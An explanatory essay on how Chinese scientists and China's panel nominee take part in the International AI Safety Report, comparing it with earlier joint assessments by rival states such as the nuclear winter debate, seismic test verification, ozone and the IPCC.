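# Chinese scientists' participation in the International AI Safety Report

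## What the Report is and what a seat on its panel allows

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. It summarises for governments what other researchers have found about what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. Its writers run no experiments and don't recommend policies. A review of this kind is called a scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, has chaired the Report (here meaning the whole series) since it began.

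The Report began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government's web page for the first full edition, thirty countries agreed there to build a shared account of the evidence, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes his job as an international mandate from those countries, the EU and the UN, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The two accounts are consistent, because many governments asked for the Report and Britain set it up.

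The UK government still runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and shares the work with Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio belongs. The second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff at the British institute and five at Mila. Less information is available about funding. A UK government press release from January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, credits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with "operational support" but gives no sum. Britain has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home for it, which they had not done when the second report came out.

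The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Its 75 contributors had about six months to write it. The first report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), had 96 contributors and followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter key updates came out in October and November 2025. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), dealt with technical safeguards and risk management. The second report, with more than 100 contributors, appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first report covered.

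### Three ways in

A researcher can take part in the Report as a member of its advisory panel, a senior adviser or a writer. Only the panel seat comes from a government.

The advisory panel comments on drafts. Governments, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate its members, and by the second report it had nominees from 29 countries and those three organisations. A government can nominate whomever it likes. In July 2025, according to the membership list on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report*, Kenya's nominee was a deputy director in its information ministry, the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and Japan's was an executive at Sony. China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the same page, panel members are also meant to share and promote the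 findings in their own countries.

Bengio chooses the senior advisers himself. They guide the writers and read drafts. The second report had 24 senior advisers, two of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He also appoints the writing team, the thirty-odd people who draft the text. One of them works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety.

Of these Chinese participants, only the panel member has any state authority, and he has rather little. The Chinese government could have nominated somebody else, or nobody, but it had no formal say in whether two Tsinghua professors advised Bengio or whether a Concordia researcher wrote for him. Nothing in the Report's procedures lets a nominee commit his government, and a panel member's comment is not a diplomatic position, even if the member is a serving official.

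The countries behind the Bletchley Declaration each got a nominee on the panel, with a right to comment on the Report, but some descriptions suggest a larger role. The Australian Government, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), calls its nominee "Australia's representative" on the panel, which sounds like an ambassador. Bengio went further in February 2024, when the panel was new, promising that these countries would "all have a hand in its writing", as the UK government quoted him in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

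### The procedures of February 2024

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024, as 33 short paragraphs in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio, as Chair, decides the scope of each edition and picks its writers, and the secretariat may suggest names. While the writers work, the panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice, with Bengio presiding. The secretariat gathers the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

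Bengio and the secretariat then try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides. He also has authority over the final wording. Panel members see a near-final text, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Two further rules limit what Bengio himself can do with the text. The Report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations, and where experts disagree, the writers must acknowledge the disagreement, explain the reasons for it, and present the debate objectively.

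The 33 paragraphs do not provide for a vote, a quorum or government approval. This is the largest difference from the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The interim report applies the dissent rule on a page headed "Differing views", which has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. Seoighe thought the tone was excessively negative and might lead policymakers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio and colleagues published the report with his objections, and Seoighe stayed on the panel. After the first report came out, he explained its subject to Irish readers in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'*, which is roughly what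 a member's promotion task involves.

That case was mild, since it involved one nominee and a complaint about tone, not a rivalry between states. Neither the first nor the second report lists a "Differing views" page in its table of contents. A reader can't tell whether everyone was content by then or whether some members disagreed but did not think a note worth the trouble.

It is unclear whether these rules still applied to the second report. The 2024 text called for a review before any further reports and limited the provisions on roles and disputes to the interim and first reports, so on a strict reading those provisions had lapsed. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the page that holds the rules, lists one change after publication, an update to the membership list in July 2025. If Bengio and the panel agreed a new version, the government did not post it there.

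The practice looks much the same in the second report. Bengio and colleagues describe the same three roles and say that the writers and the Chair took in reviewers' comments "where appropriate". They add that the panel gave "technical feedback only", and their account of the process does not mention footnotes for dissenters. The old procedures most likely carried over by habit, but it is uncertain whether a nominee in 2026 could still have insisted on a footnote.

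The British government has a closer view of the drafting than other governments do. Its officials staff much of the secretariat, which advises Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suit policymakers, and which handles the panel's comments. It is defensible to say that governments could argue for changes to the first report but not order them. The UK government makes a stronger claim, that neither industry nor any government influenced the report's content. That can hardly be literally true, since several panel members were serving officials and the writers considered their feedback.

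### A nominee objects to a sentence

The second report has a section on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues write there that "developers of open-weight models should not release models without evaluating risks". The objection that follows this real quotation is invented, on the assumption that the 2024 rules still held.

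Suppose a nominee comes from a country whose leading companies publish their models' weights. The nominee reads the draft and complains that the sentence singles out open models, although a closed model can also do harm if its developer skips the tests. The nominee adds that "should not" is a recommendation and the Report makes none, which is a fair point on a plain reading. The comment goes to the secretariat, which passes it on.

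The writers may agree and replace the sentence with a finding, for instance that testing before release matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them afterwards. The nominee would then have changed the text by persuasion. Anthropic, Meta and dozens of civil society groups also reviewed the second report, and any of them could have got the same edit with the same argument.

Or the writers may decide that the nominee has pointed to a real dispute among researchers, and describe it. The nominee needs evidence that experts disagree to persuade them of this. A ministry's dislike of the sentence would not be enough.

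If neither happens, the panel discusses the point and Bengio looks for wording that everyone can accept. If he finds none and keeps the sentence, the nominee can ask for a note of dissent. The note would appear under the nominee's name and country, as Seoighe's did, and the sentence would stay unchanged. A nominee who does not want the publicity can drop the objection, and readers will see no trace of it.

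A government might still be angry enough to withdraw its nominee. It would then lose access to the drafts, and Bengio could publish anyway. The second report came out with no American nominee listed.

A nominee who loses an argument in one edition of the Report can also reopen it in the next, as its treatment of open release shows. In the first report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a high-level consensus had emerged on judging open release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. A year later, the second report presented marginal risk as one approach, hard to apply in practice, and warned that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Nobody has published the reasons for the change, and the panel may have had no part in it.

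None of these paths includes a veto. The sentence does not bind the objecting government either. Its companies can keep releasing untested model weights, its regulators can keep allowing it, and the rules set no penalty for a nominee who does not promote the Report at home.

### What "backed by" can mean

The interim and first reports carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of any government that supported the work. The second report's disclaimer is that the text does not *necessarily* represent them. This wording allows that a government may agree with the whole text, but it gives no grounds for assuming that any does. The disclaimer covers Bengio, the Chair, even though he has the final say over the text. He is answerable for a summary of other people's research, and the contributors to the first report wrote that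 they continued to disagree with one another on questions minor and major.

Publicity for the Report has been less precise. In January 2025 the UK government announced that more than 30 countries, including China and the United States, had mandated the Report, and that 30 countries had nominated its 100 experts. Under the government's own rules, countries had nominated only the panel, about a third of that number. The release for the second report, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), is more careful. In it, the Office of the Chair wrote that an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations backs the Report. The backing therefore comes from a panel of individuals. It could easily be misreported as "backed by 30 countries", which would be wrong if it suggested that 30 governments had endorsed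 the findings.

For a state such as China, backing the Report means only that its government joined in asking for it and named a scientist to the panel, and that the scientist had the chance to comment. It does not show that either the government or the scientist accepts a given finding. Part of the attraction for a government wary of its rivals is that it can take a seat without conceding anything. For the same reason, the seat is weak evidence of what the government thinks.

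An empty seat is also hard to interpret, because the government may simply not have nominated anyone yet. In July 2025 the UK government listed Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", and seven months later both had nominees on the second report's panel. Showing that a government refused a seat requires further evidence, such as a statement from that government.

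## How rival states shared scientific assessments before 2023

Scientists from rival states were studying common dangers together decades before the Report existed, and political scientists have tried to work out when this changes what governments do. One influential answer came from an issue of the journal *International Organization* devoted to the subject. Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992), defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge policymakers need from that field. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project.

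Specialists gain influence when governments are uncertain. A minister who hears that the ozone layer may be thinning can't tell from political experience where the country's interest lies, because that depends on atmospheric chemistry and on what other countries do. So the minister asks specialists, and either adopts the interest they identify or works one out from their explanation. If specialists in several capitals hold the same beliefs about causes, their governments may adopt compatible policies. The effect lasts longer when these specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats.

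Haas wrote that the international distribution of power still strongly conditions how far states follow experts' advice. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. Twenty years later Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often one case at a time. That makes it hard to know how often such communities fail. The Report's contributors fit the definition only in part, since they disagree about a good deal and may not recommend policies. This may matter less than it seems, because Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that the American arms control specialists who helped create a shared international understanding of nuclear weapons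 were themselves several factions with some common ground.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

A second line of research concerns why governments take up some scientific assessments and ignore others. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) compared cases ranging from climate change to water management. They concluded that potential users must see an assessment as relevant (their word is "salient"), credible and legitimate. Officials see an assessment as relevant if they think it bears on a decision they have to make, credible if they believe the data and the reasoning, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns.

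The audience judges all three, so a text that readers in London consider legitimate can seem suspect to readers in Delhi. An assessment that falls short on any of them probably won't have influence, and meeting all three doesn't guarantee it. Clark and colleagues presented these claims as propositions that their cases support, not as tested laws, and all the cases concern the environment or natural resources.

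Participation by a country's own scientists mainly affects an assessment's legitimacy. Governments tend to suspect that other governments spread information to gain an advantage, and a minister usually can't check the science alone. A scientist from the minister's country who attended the drafting meetings can report whether foreign colleagues listened to objections, and can vouch for the evidence. In one chapter of the book, Frank Biermann examines India, where global reports on climate and biodiversity carried far less weight than in richer countries, and looks at which countries the experts came from.

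The scientists whom a government trusts may not be the best in the field. Clark and colleagues found that steps to improve one of the three qualities often damaged another. A panel of trusted officials may look legitimate to the governments that sent them but not very credible to anyone else.

### Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1985

In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause months of freezing temperatures. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate that followed among scientists and policymakers for the rest of the decade. In autumn 1983, four Soviet scientists spoke by satellite from Moscow to a conference of some 600 people, as Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported, and two Soviet groups published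 models that pointed to the same outcome. Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmation".

Soviet research on nuclear winter was not very independent of Western work. Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, found that Soviet scientists had taken their war scenarios and smoke estimates from Western studies. In the best-known case, they had run them on an obsolete Western climate model. Sagan had asked which war scenarios the Soviet scientists thought likely, but got no answer because Soviet war plans were secret. American critics attacked the hypothesis in print, while no Soviet critic did. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for Goure's study, so his view of Soviet motives calls for caution, but his points about borrowed data concern published papers that others could check.

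American intelligence analysts reached a similar view in the CIA report *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). They reported that Soviet scientists admitted large uncertainties in private and denied them in public. They expected no change in Soviet weapons policy from the research alone, because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no sign of the United States changing its own weapons programmes in response. Each government could take the other's inaction as evidence that the danger was mainly a talking point.

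The analysts also suggested that growth in Moscow's civil defence food stocks might show it had come to believe the finding. This would be much better evidence than speeches. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests, so a government that expected one would need larger stocks to survive for about a year.

The forecast was about the Soviet leadership before Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In a 2000 interview, he said that models made by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. This is a politician's recollection fifteen years later, and he didn't tie the models to any particular decision. Still, it is some reason to think that even weak joint science can reach a leader who is willing to listen.

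### Measuring nuclear tests, 1986 to 1990

Soviet and American seismologists did better with a narrower question, which was how large a given underground explosion had been. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each test to 150 kilotons. To estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, American officials used a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give in this form:

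M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the explosive yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known size. The Americans had fitted theirs to tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much more seismic energy than the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size looks larger in Kazakhstan. The bias correction should remove the difference. When American scientists applied the Nevada formula to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

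In 1977 reviewers advising the US Air Force recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty. A better correction would have removed most of the grounds for these accusations.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The group quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a participant's memoir. By mid-July American seismologists had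 instruments running in Kazakhstan. The project was private on the American side, but on the Soviet side the leadership backed it and put Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and a friend of Gorbachev, in charge.

In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. It preferred CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's yield using a cable in a hole about ten metres away and is useless for detecting secret tests. At a joint experiment with Soviet scientists in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX reportedly put the yield of an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, Soviet seismologists measuring from a distance put it at 140 kilotons.

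In 1990 the American government stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations, and on 25 September the Senate consented to ratification. There was still no complete test ban. The joint stations' share of the credit is debatable. The Russian historians Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, hold that the project restarted stalled talks and showed that the allegations of Soviet breaches were mistaken. Van der Vink and Paine think that verification was never the main obstacle, and that successive administrations used it as an excuse to continue testing. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was not neutral. The two accounts are compatible, because the joint work could help establish how large the explosions were without resolving whether Washington wanted to stop them.

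### Ozone, 1974 to 1991

Ozone is the usual example of success. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. For a decade national bodies assessed the threat separately and disagreed about how much ozone would be lost. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 American and international agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists, which governments could use in place of the competing national ones. On 16 September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to cut the main CFCs by half.

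Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol required the parties to review its controls against new scientific assessments at least every four years, so a government could accept a moderate cut in CFCs without settling the science first. By 1990 the evidence against CFCs was strong, and the parties agreed in London to phase them out by 2000.

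Haas describes the ozone scientists and their allies in government as an epistemic community that framed the problem and identified specific policies. But ozone was an easy issue for rival states to cooperate on. CFCs had little military value, few companies made them, and substitutes were in development. The hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community rather than between the Cold War blocs, and the negotiators let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan.

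China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It joined in 1991, after the 1990 London meeting had set up a fund to help developing countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Better science alone had not been enough to persuade China to join.

### China and the climate panel

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the longest-running test of whether China will work within a shared assessment. Chinese scientists have co-chaired its working group on the physical science since the late 1990s. Volunteer researchers write each full report. Governments then meet to *approve* the summary for policymakers, sentence by sentence and by consensus, and the authors attend to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments only *accept* the full report, without negotiating its text.

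The best-documented dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, over the summary on how to reduce emissions. Delegates from 107 countries attended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups, which placed China in the upper-middle-income group. One of its graphs, according to the Center for American Progress, showed that emissions from that group had risen steeply between 2000 and 2010 and had driven the global increase.

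Representatives of China, Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those who objected to the summary's grouping of countries by income, the IPCC author David Victor told National Geographic (2014). According to Third World Resurgence, a magazine sympathetic to the developing countries, they argued that the method was scientifically flawed and that the income groups had displaced the usual division into developed and developing countries. They also feared the effect on the UN climate negotiations, where that division determined who had to cut emissions. After five days, the delegates removed the income-group text and graphs from the summary.

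The same material stayed in the technical summary and the full report, and Victor and colleagues published a deleted chart in *Science* that July. So China and its allies had kept a finding out of only the pages that ministers were most likely to read.

Some authors wanted to shield the process from governments after this. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, all IPCC authors, replied in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that doing so would probably make the reports less relevant to policy. Another author, Charles Kolstad, told National Geographic that he found it gratifying how much the diplomats cared about the text. Approval commits governments to the wording. A government that has approved a summary line by line can hardly call it foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. But the process takes time and makes the summaries less sharp, and a government can approve a sentence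 without acting on it.

In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth session in a row to agree when the next set of IPCC reports should appear. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four schedules still under discussion, on which the last of the three main reports would come out between September 2028 and July 2029. One camp wants all three in 2028, so that they can inform the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress. The other considers that timetable too compressed and objects to fitting the science to a political calendar. When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls partial, and again postponed a decision on the schedule.

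China was among the countries that resisted the faster schedule when it hosted an IPCC session in Hangzhou in February 2025. The United States sent no delegation to that session, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from the IPCC, for reasons that no change to the drafting rules would have addressed. American researchers still write for the IPCC because universities and scientific societies formed an alliance to nominate them in the government's place. China, which fought over the graph in 2014, has remained a member throughout.

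### What carries over to AI

In each of these cases, scientists were arguing about physical quantities. A kiloton means the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and an ozone reading from a British instrument can be compared with one from an American satellite. There is no comparable unit for an AI system's tendency to deceive its users or escape their control. Researchers test for these tendencies, but the results depend heavily on how they set up the test. Companies also replace their models within months, whereas the rock at the Kazakhstan test site stayed the same.

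The data were also mostly public, or became so. Nuclear winter is the exception, because the Soviet scientists had no war scenarios of their own that they could publish, and the joint science on it was the weakest. AI is closer to nuclear winter than to ozone, because the companies that build the strongest models own much of the evidence about them, and both governments regard the technology as a source of military and economic power.

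A handful of famous cases suggest four conditions under which a shared assessment can help rivals understand a danger together. But they can't prove a general rule, and any of the successes may have had causes that nobody recorded.

1. Researchers on both sides can check the decisive evidence for themselves. The seismologists could do this and the Soviet nuclear winter modellers could not. For AI it would mean that Chinese and American researchers can each run the same safety test on the same model, or on comparable ones, and compare the results. A company's own description of its model is not enough.

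2. The scientists who take part can reach their governments and are free to contradict them. Velikhov had the access, but Soviet scientists did not publish doubts about nuclear winter. For AI one would look for participants who brief senior officials, and for at least one published finding that their own government would have preferred not to see.

3. Governments can object while the text is being written, but they can't remove evidence from the full version. In 2014 the IPCC met this condition, at the cost of a weaker summary. For AI the thing to check is whether a finding that a government dislikes stays in print with its evidence after the objection.

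4. The findings bear on a decision that the governments face and can take without handing their rival an advantage. Ozone met this condition once substitutes and money were available, and nuclear winter did not. For AI one has to name the decision, for instance whether to require tests before a company releases a model, and ask whether Beijing or Washington would take it if the other did nothing.

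## From Bletchley to the first report, 2023 to January 2025

The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some members of the governing party. China has a seat on the advisory panel because it attended.

In July 2023, months before the summit, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, argued against leaving China out. He said Chinese researchers were doing very important work on AI and raising legitimate questions about how to respond to it, The National (2023) reported. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September. According to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he said the government could not keep the British public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, a minister used nearly the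 same words and called the invitation a matter of national interest. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China.

Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her argument that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She also said the concerns that led Britain to remove Huawei from its 5G network should have counted here. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a harder line on Beijing, still welcomed the invitation. He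 saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he didn't want to exclude it before talks had started.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) replied on 26 October that no country could take AI seriously without at least trying to bring the other leading powers into the discussion. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, made the safety case more precisely in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that the world would not be safe if China had one method of making AI safe and everywhere else had another.

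The Report contains no promises to break, so Truss's point about broken promises, though a good one against a treaty, doesn't apply to it. Seely's worry matters for joint tests of unreleased models, where a visitor might learn something, but much less for a review of research that anyone can read. The objection about appearances is harder to answer, because a seat gives the Chinese government some standing as a responsible AI power, whatever it does with the technology at home.

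In the same speech Sunak proposed an expert panel modelled on the IPCC, with members nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit. Inviting China to Bletchley therefore meant offering it a place on the panel. The critics focused on the summit, but Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) predicted that Britain would also invite China to join a new international research body, which would set that body apart from existing transatlantic and European ones.

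China's attendance at the Bletchley summit was uncertain. The United States had just tightened its controls on AI chip exports, and a day later Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for cooperation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House thought China was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

### What China signed and what it did not

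Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session on 1 November. The delegation asked for developing countries to have a greater say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* adds that Wu called for AI to remain under human control and offered to contribute to an international mechanism "with broad participation".

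China signed the summit's declaration that day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether on purpose or by accident, and mentions "unintended issues of control". The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop "respective" policies. They recognised that their approaches might differ, so China could sign without changing its regulations.

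On the second day Sunak gathered a smaller group of countries that Britain called like-minded. China was not on the published list, and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The next day his ministry announced that he had attended, as Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Protocol may also have played a part, because Wu was junior to the others present. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, considered his presence necessary because of China's position in AI development and the spread of its technology outside the Western democracies.

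The British government published two statements that day, and only one includes China. Its *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten companies that discussed how governments and developers should work together on testing. Neither China nor any Chinese company is among them, although Alibaba and Tencent had sent people to the summit. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not backed the plan. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), which announced Bengio's commission, lists China among the countries that agreed to support his work. China therefore joined the review of published research but not the testing of models, and this division became more formal a year later when the institutes' network formed without China.

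The UK government's rules of February 2024 let every nation present at Bletchley nominate a panel member. China could therefore nominate a member because Britain had chosen to invite it to the summit, but Britain could not choose the nominee.

The rules also called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, which might have caused trouble after the Seoul summit in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China did not sign the summit's declaration, which called for expanding the network of safety institutes, among other things. China's nominee still kept his seat.

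### The nominee

That nominee, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research academy. He works on AI modelled on the brain, and on the ethics and governance of AI. SCAI's biography, *Yi ZENG* (2025), lists him as a member of China's national committee for AI governance, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and an expert for the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

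He was well known to the British organisers. At Bletchley he chaired the roundtable on unpredictable leaps in AI capability. According to the UK government's summary (2023), the participants agreed that frontier systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier. No public document explains why the Chinese government picked him or which ministry did so, but he was an obvious choice because he already sat on a national committee and had chaired a session at the summit.

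Zeng's later work shows how close he is to the Chinese state. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The contributors included the three big state-owned telecoms companies, the China Internet Network Information Center, and a research academy that advises the industry ministry.

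The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences under "academia and civil society" among those attending Bletchley, and Concordia AI's newsletter counted it among the non-governmental participants. The label suits a state academy less well than a university department, but it does fit Zeng's role on the panel, where he advises Bengio as a scientist and does not negotiate for Beijing.

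### The advisers and the writer

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the two senior advisers, both work at Tsinghua University. Yao, a theoretical computer scientist and Turing Award winner, heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Fortune (2024) describes him as the mentor of some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs. Zhang was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

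Tsinghua is a state university, so neither man is independent of the state in the way a Princeton professor is. But Bengio appointed them without needing a ministry to nominate them. There is no public record of whether they asked anyone in Beijing for permission.

Bengio already knew Yao and Zhang. In October 2023, a few weeks before Bletchley, the three of them and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened a meeting of scientists at Ditchley Park near Oxford. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks in which nobody negotiates for a government. The meeting's joint statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. It called on governments to make developers register models above a certain level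 of capability, and on the leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Nineteen people, including Zeng, signed the Ditchley statement. Eight of them later had a named role in the first report: Bengio, Zeng, five senior advisers and a writer. This helps explain how Bengio so quickly found Chinese scientists willing to join. It also means that the Chinese advisers are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. Bengio's appointees from the United States included believers in catastrophic risk as well as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such forecasts. But both of his Chinese senior advisers had signed the statement, as had the government's nominee. None of the three is an obvious ally for a Chinese researcher who thinks the fear of losing control of AI is overblown.

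The writer, Kwan Yee Ng, was a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, attended Bletchley. The Beijing organisation publishes an English-language newsletter on AI safety in China and brings Chinese and foreign researchers together at conferences. Ng has no government post on record. Concordia AI is evidently on good terms with the authorities, since a Shanghai city official opened its 2024 forum there. It could hardly arrange such meetings otherwise, but this does not mean it speaks for the authorities.

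Two more contributors to the interim report, the writer Leila Khalatbari and the senior adviser Pascale Fung, came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Fung then moved to Meta. Both count as Chinese participants in a tally of researchers from institutions under Chinese sovereignty, but their involvement is weak evidence about the Report's connections in Beijing.

### What the Chinese participants contributed

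The contributor lists do not match writers to chapters, so it is impossible to tell which passages Ng drafted. The secretariat does not publish the panel's comments. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel for helping to shape the scope at the start and for later commenting on the full draft, but he does not single out any member.

In the UK government's May 2024 press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Zeng said he was glad that his "major suggestions" had gone into the report "at different levels from the beginning to the final version". He didn't say what the suggestions were. He praised the report for starting from a long-term view, but added that the report would not be enough to prevent all the risks it discussed.

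Zeng's statement is weak evidence because it comes from a nominee in a press release promoting the report, and it can't be checked without the drafts. Still, he claimed more than politeness required. Most of the other contributors quoted in the release simply praised the report. Yao, for example, called it "a timely and authoritative account on the vital issue of AI safety." His comment gave the report a famous scientist's endorsement but didn't indicate what he had advised.

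The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a "Differing views" page with two entries, both by Seoighe, the Irish nominee, about the report's tone and gaps. Zeng could also have recorded an objection there but did not.

Zeng's remark about the suggestions and the absence of a Chinese dissent probably mean that he was content. But the interim report was also easy to accept. It concluded that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst risks were or when they might occur, which governments could accept whether they feared those risks or dismissed them. The absence of a dissent is therefore poor evidence that the Chinese government agreed with the findings.

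### Shanghai, July 2024

Bengio presented the interim findings in China on 5 July 2024, at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the published account, which Concordia AI wrote, he went through the key findings and stressed how far current technical methods fall short of reducing the risks. He then called for international cooperation, risk thresholds, early-warning mechanisms and investment in AI that is safe by design. These proposals were his own, since the Report makes no recommendations.

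Zhang spoke in the same session. His concerns included loss of control and the existential risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at almost any mental task. He suggested that 10 per cent of AI research and development should go to safety. Nine months earlier, at Ditchley Park, he had signed a statement asking leading companies to devote at least a third of theirs.

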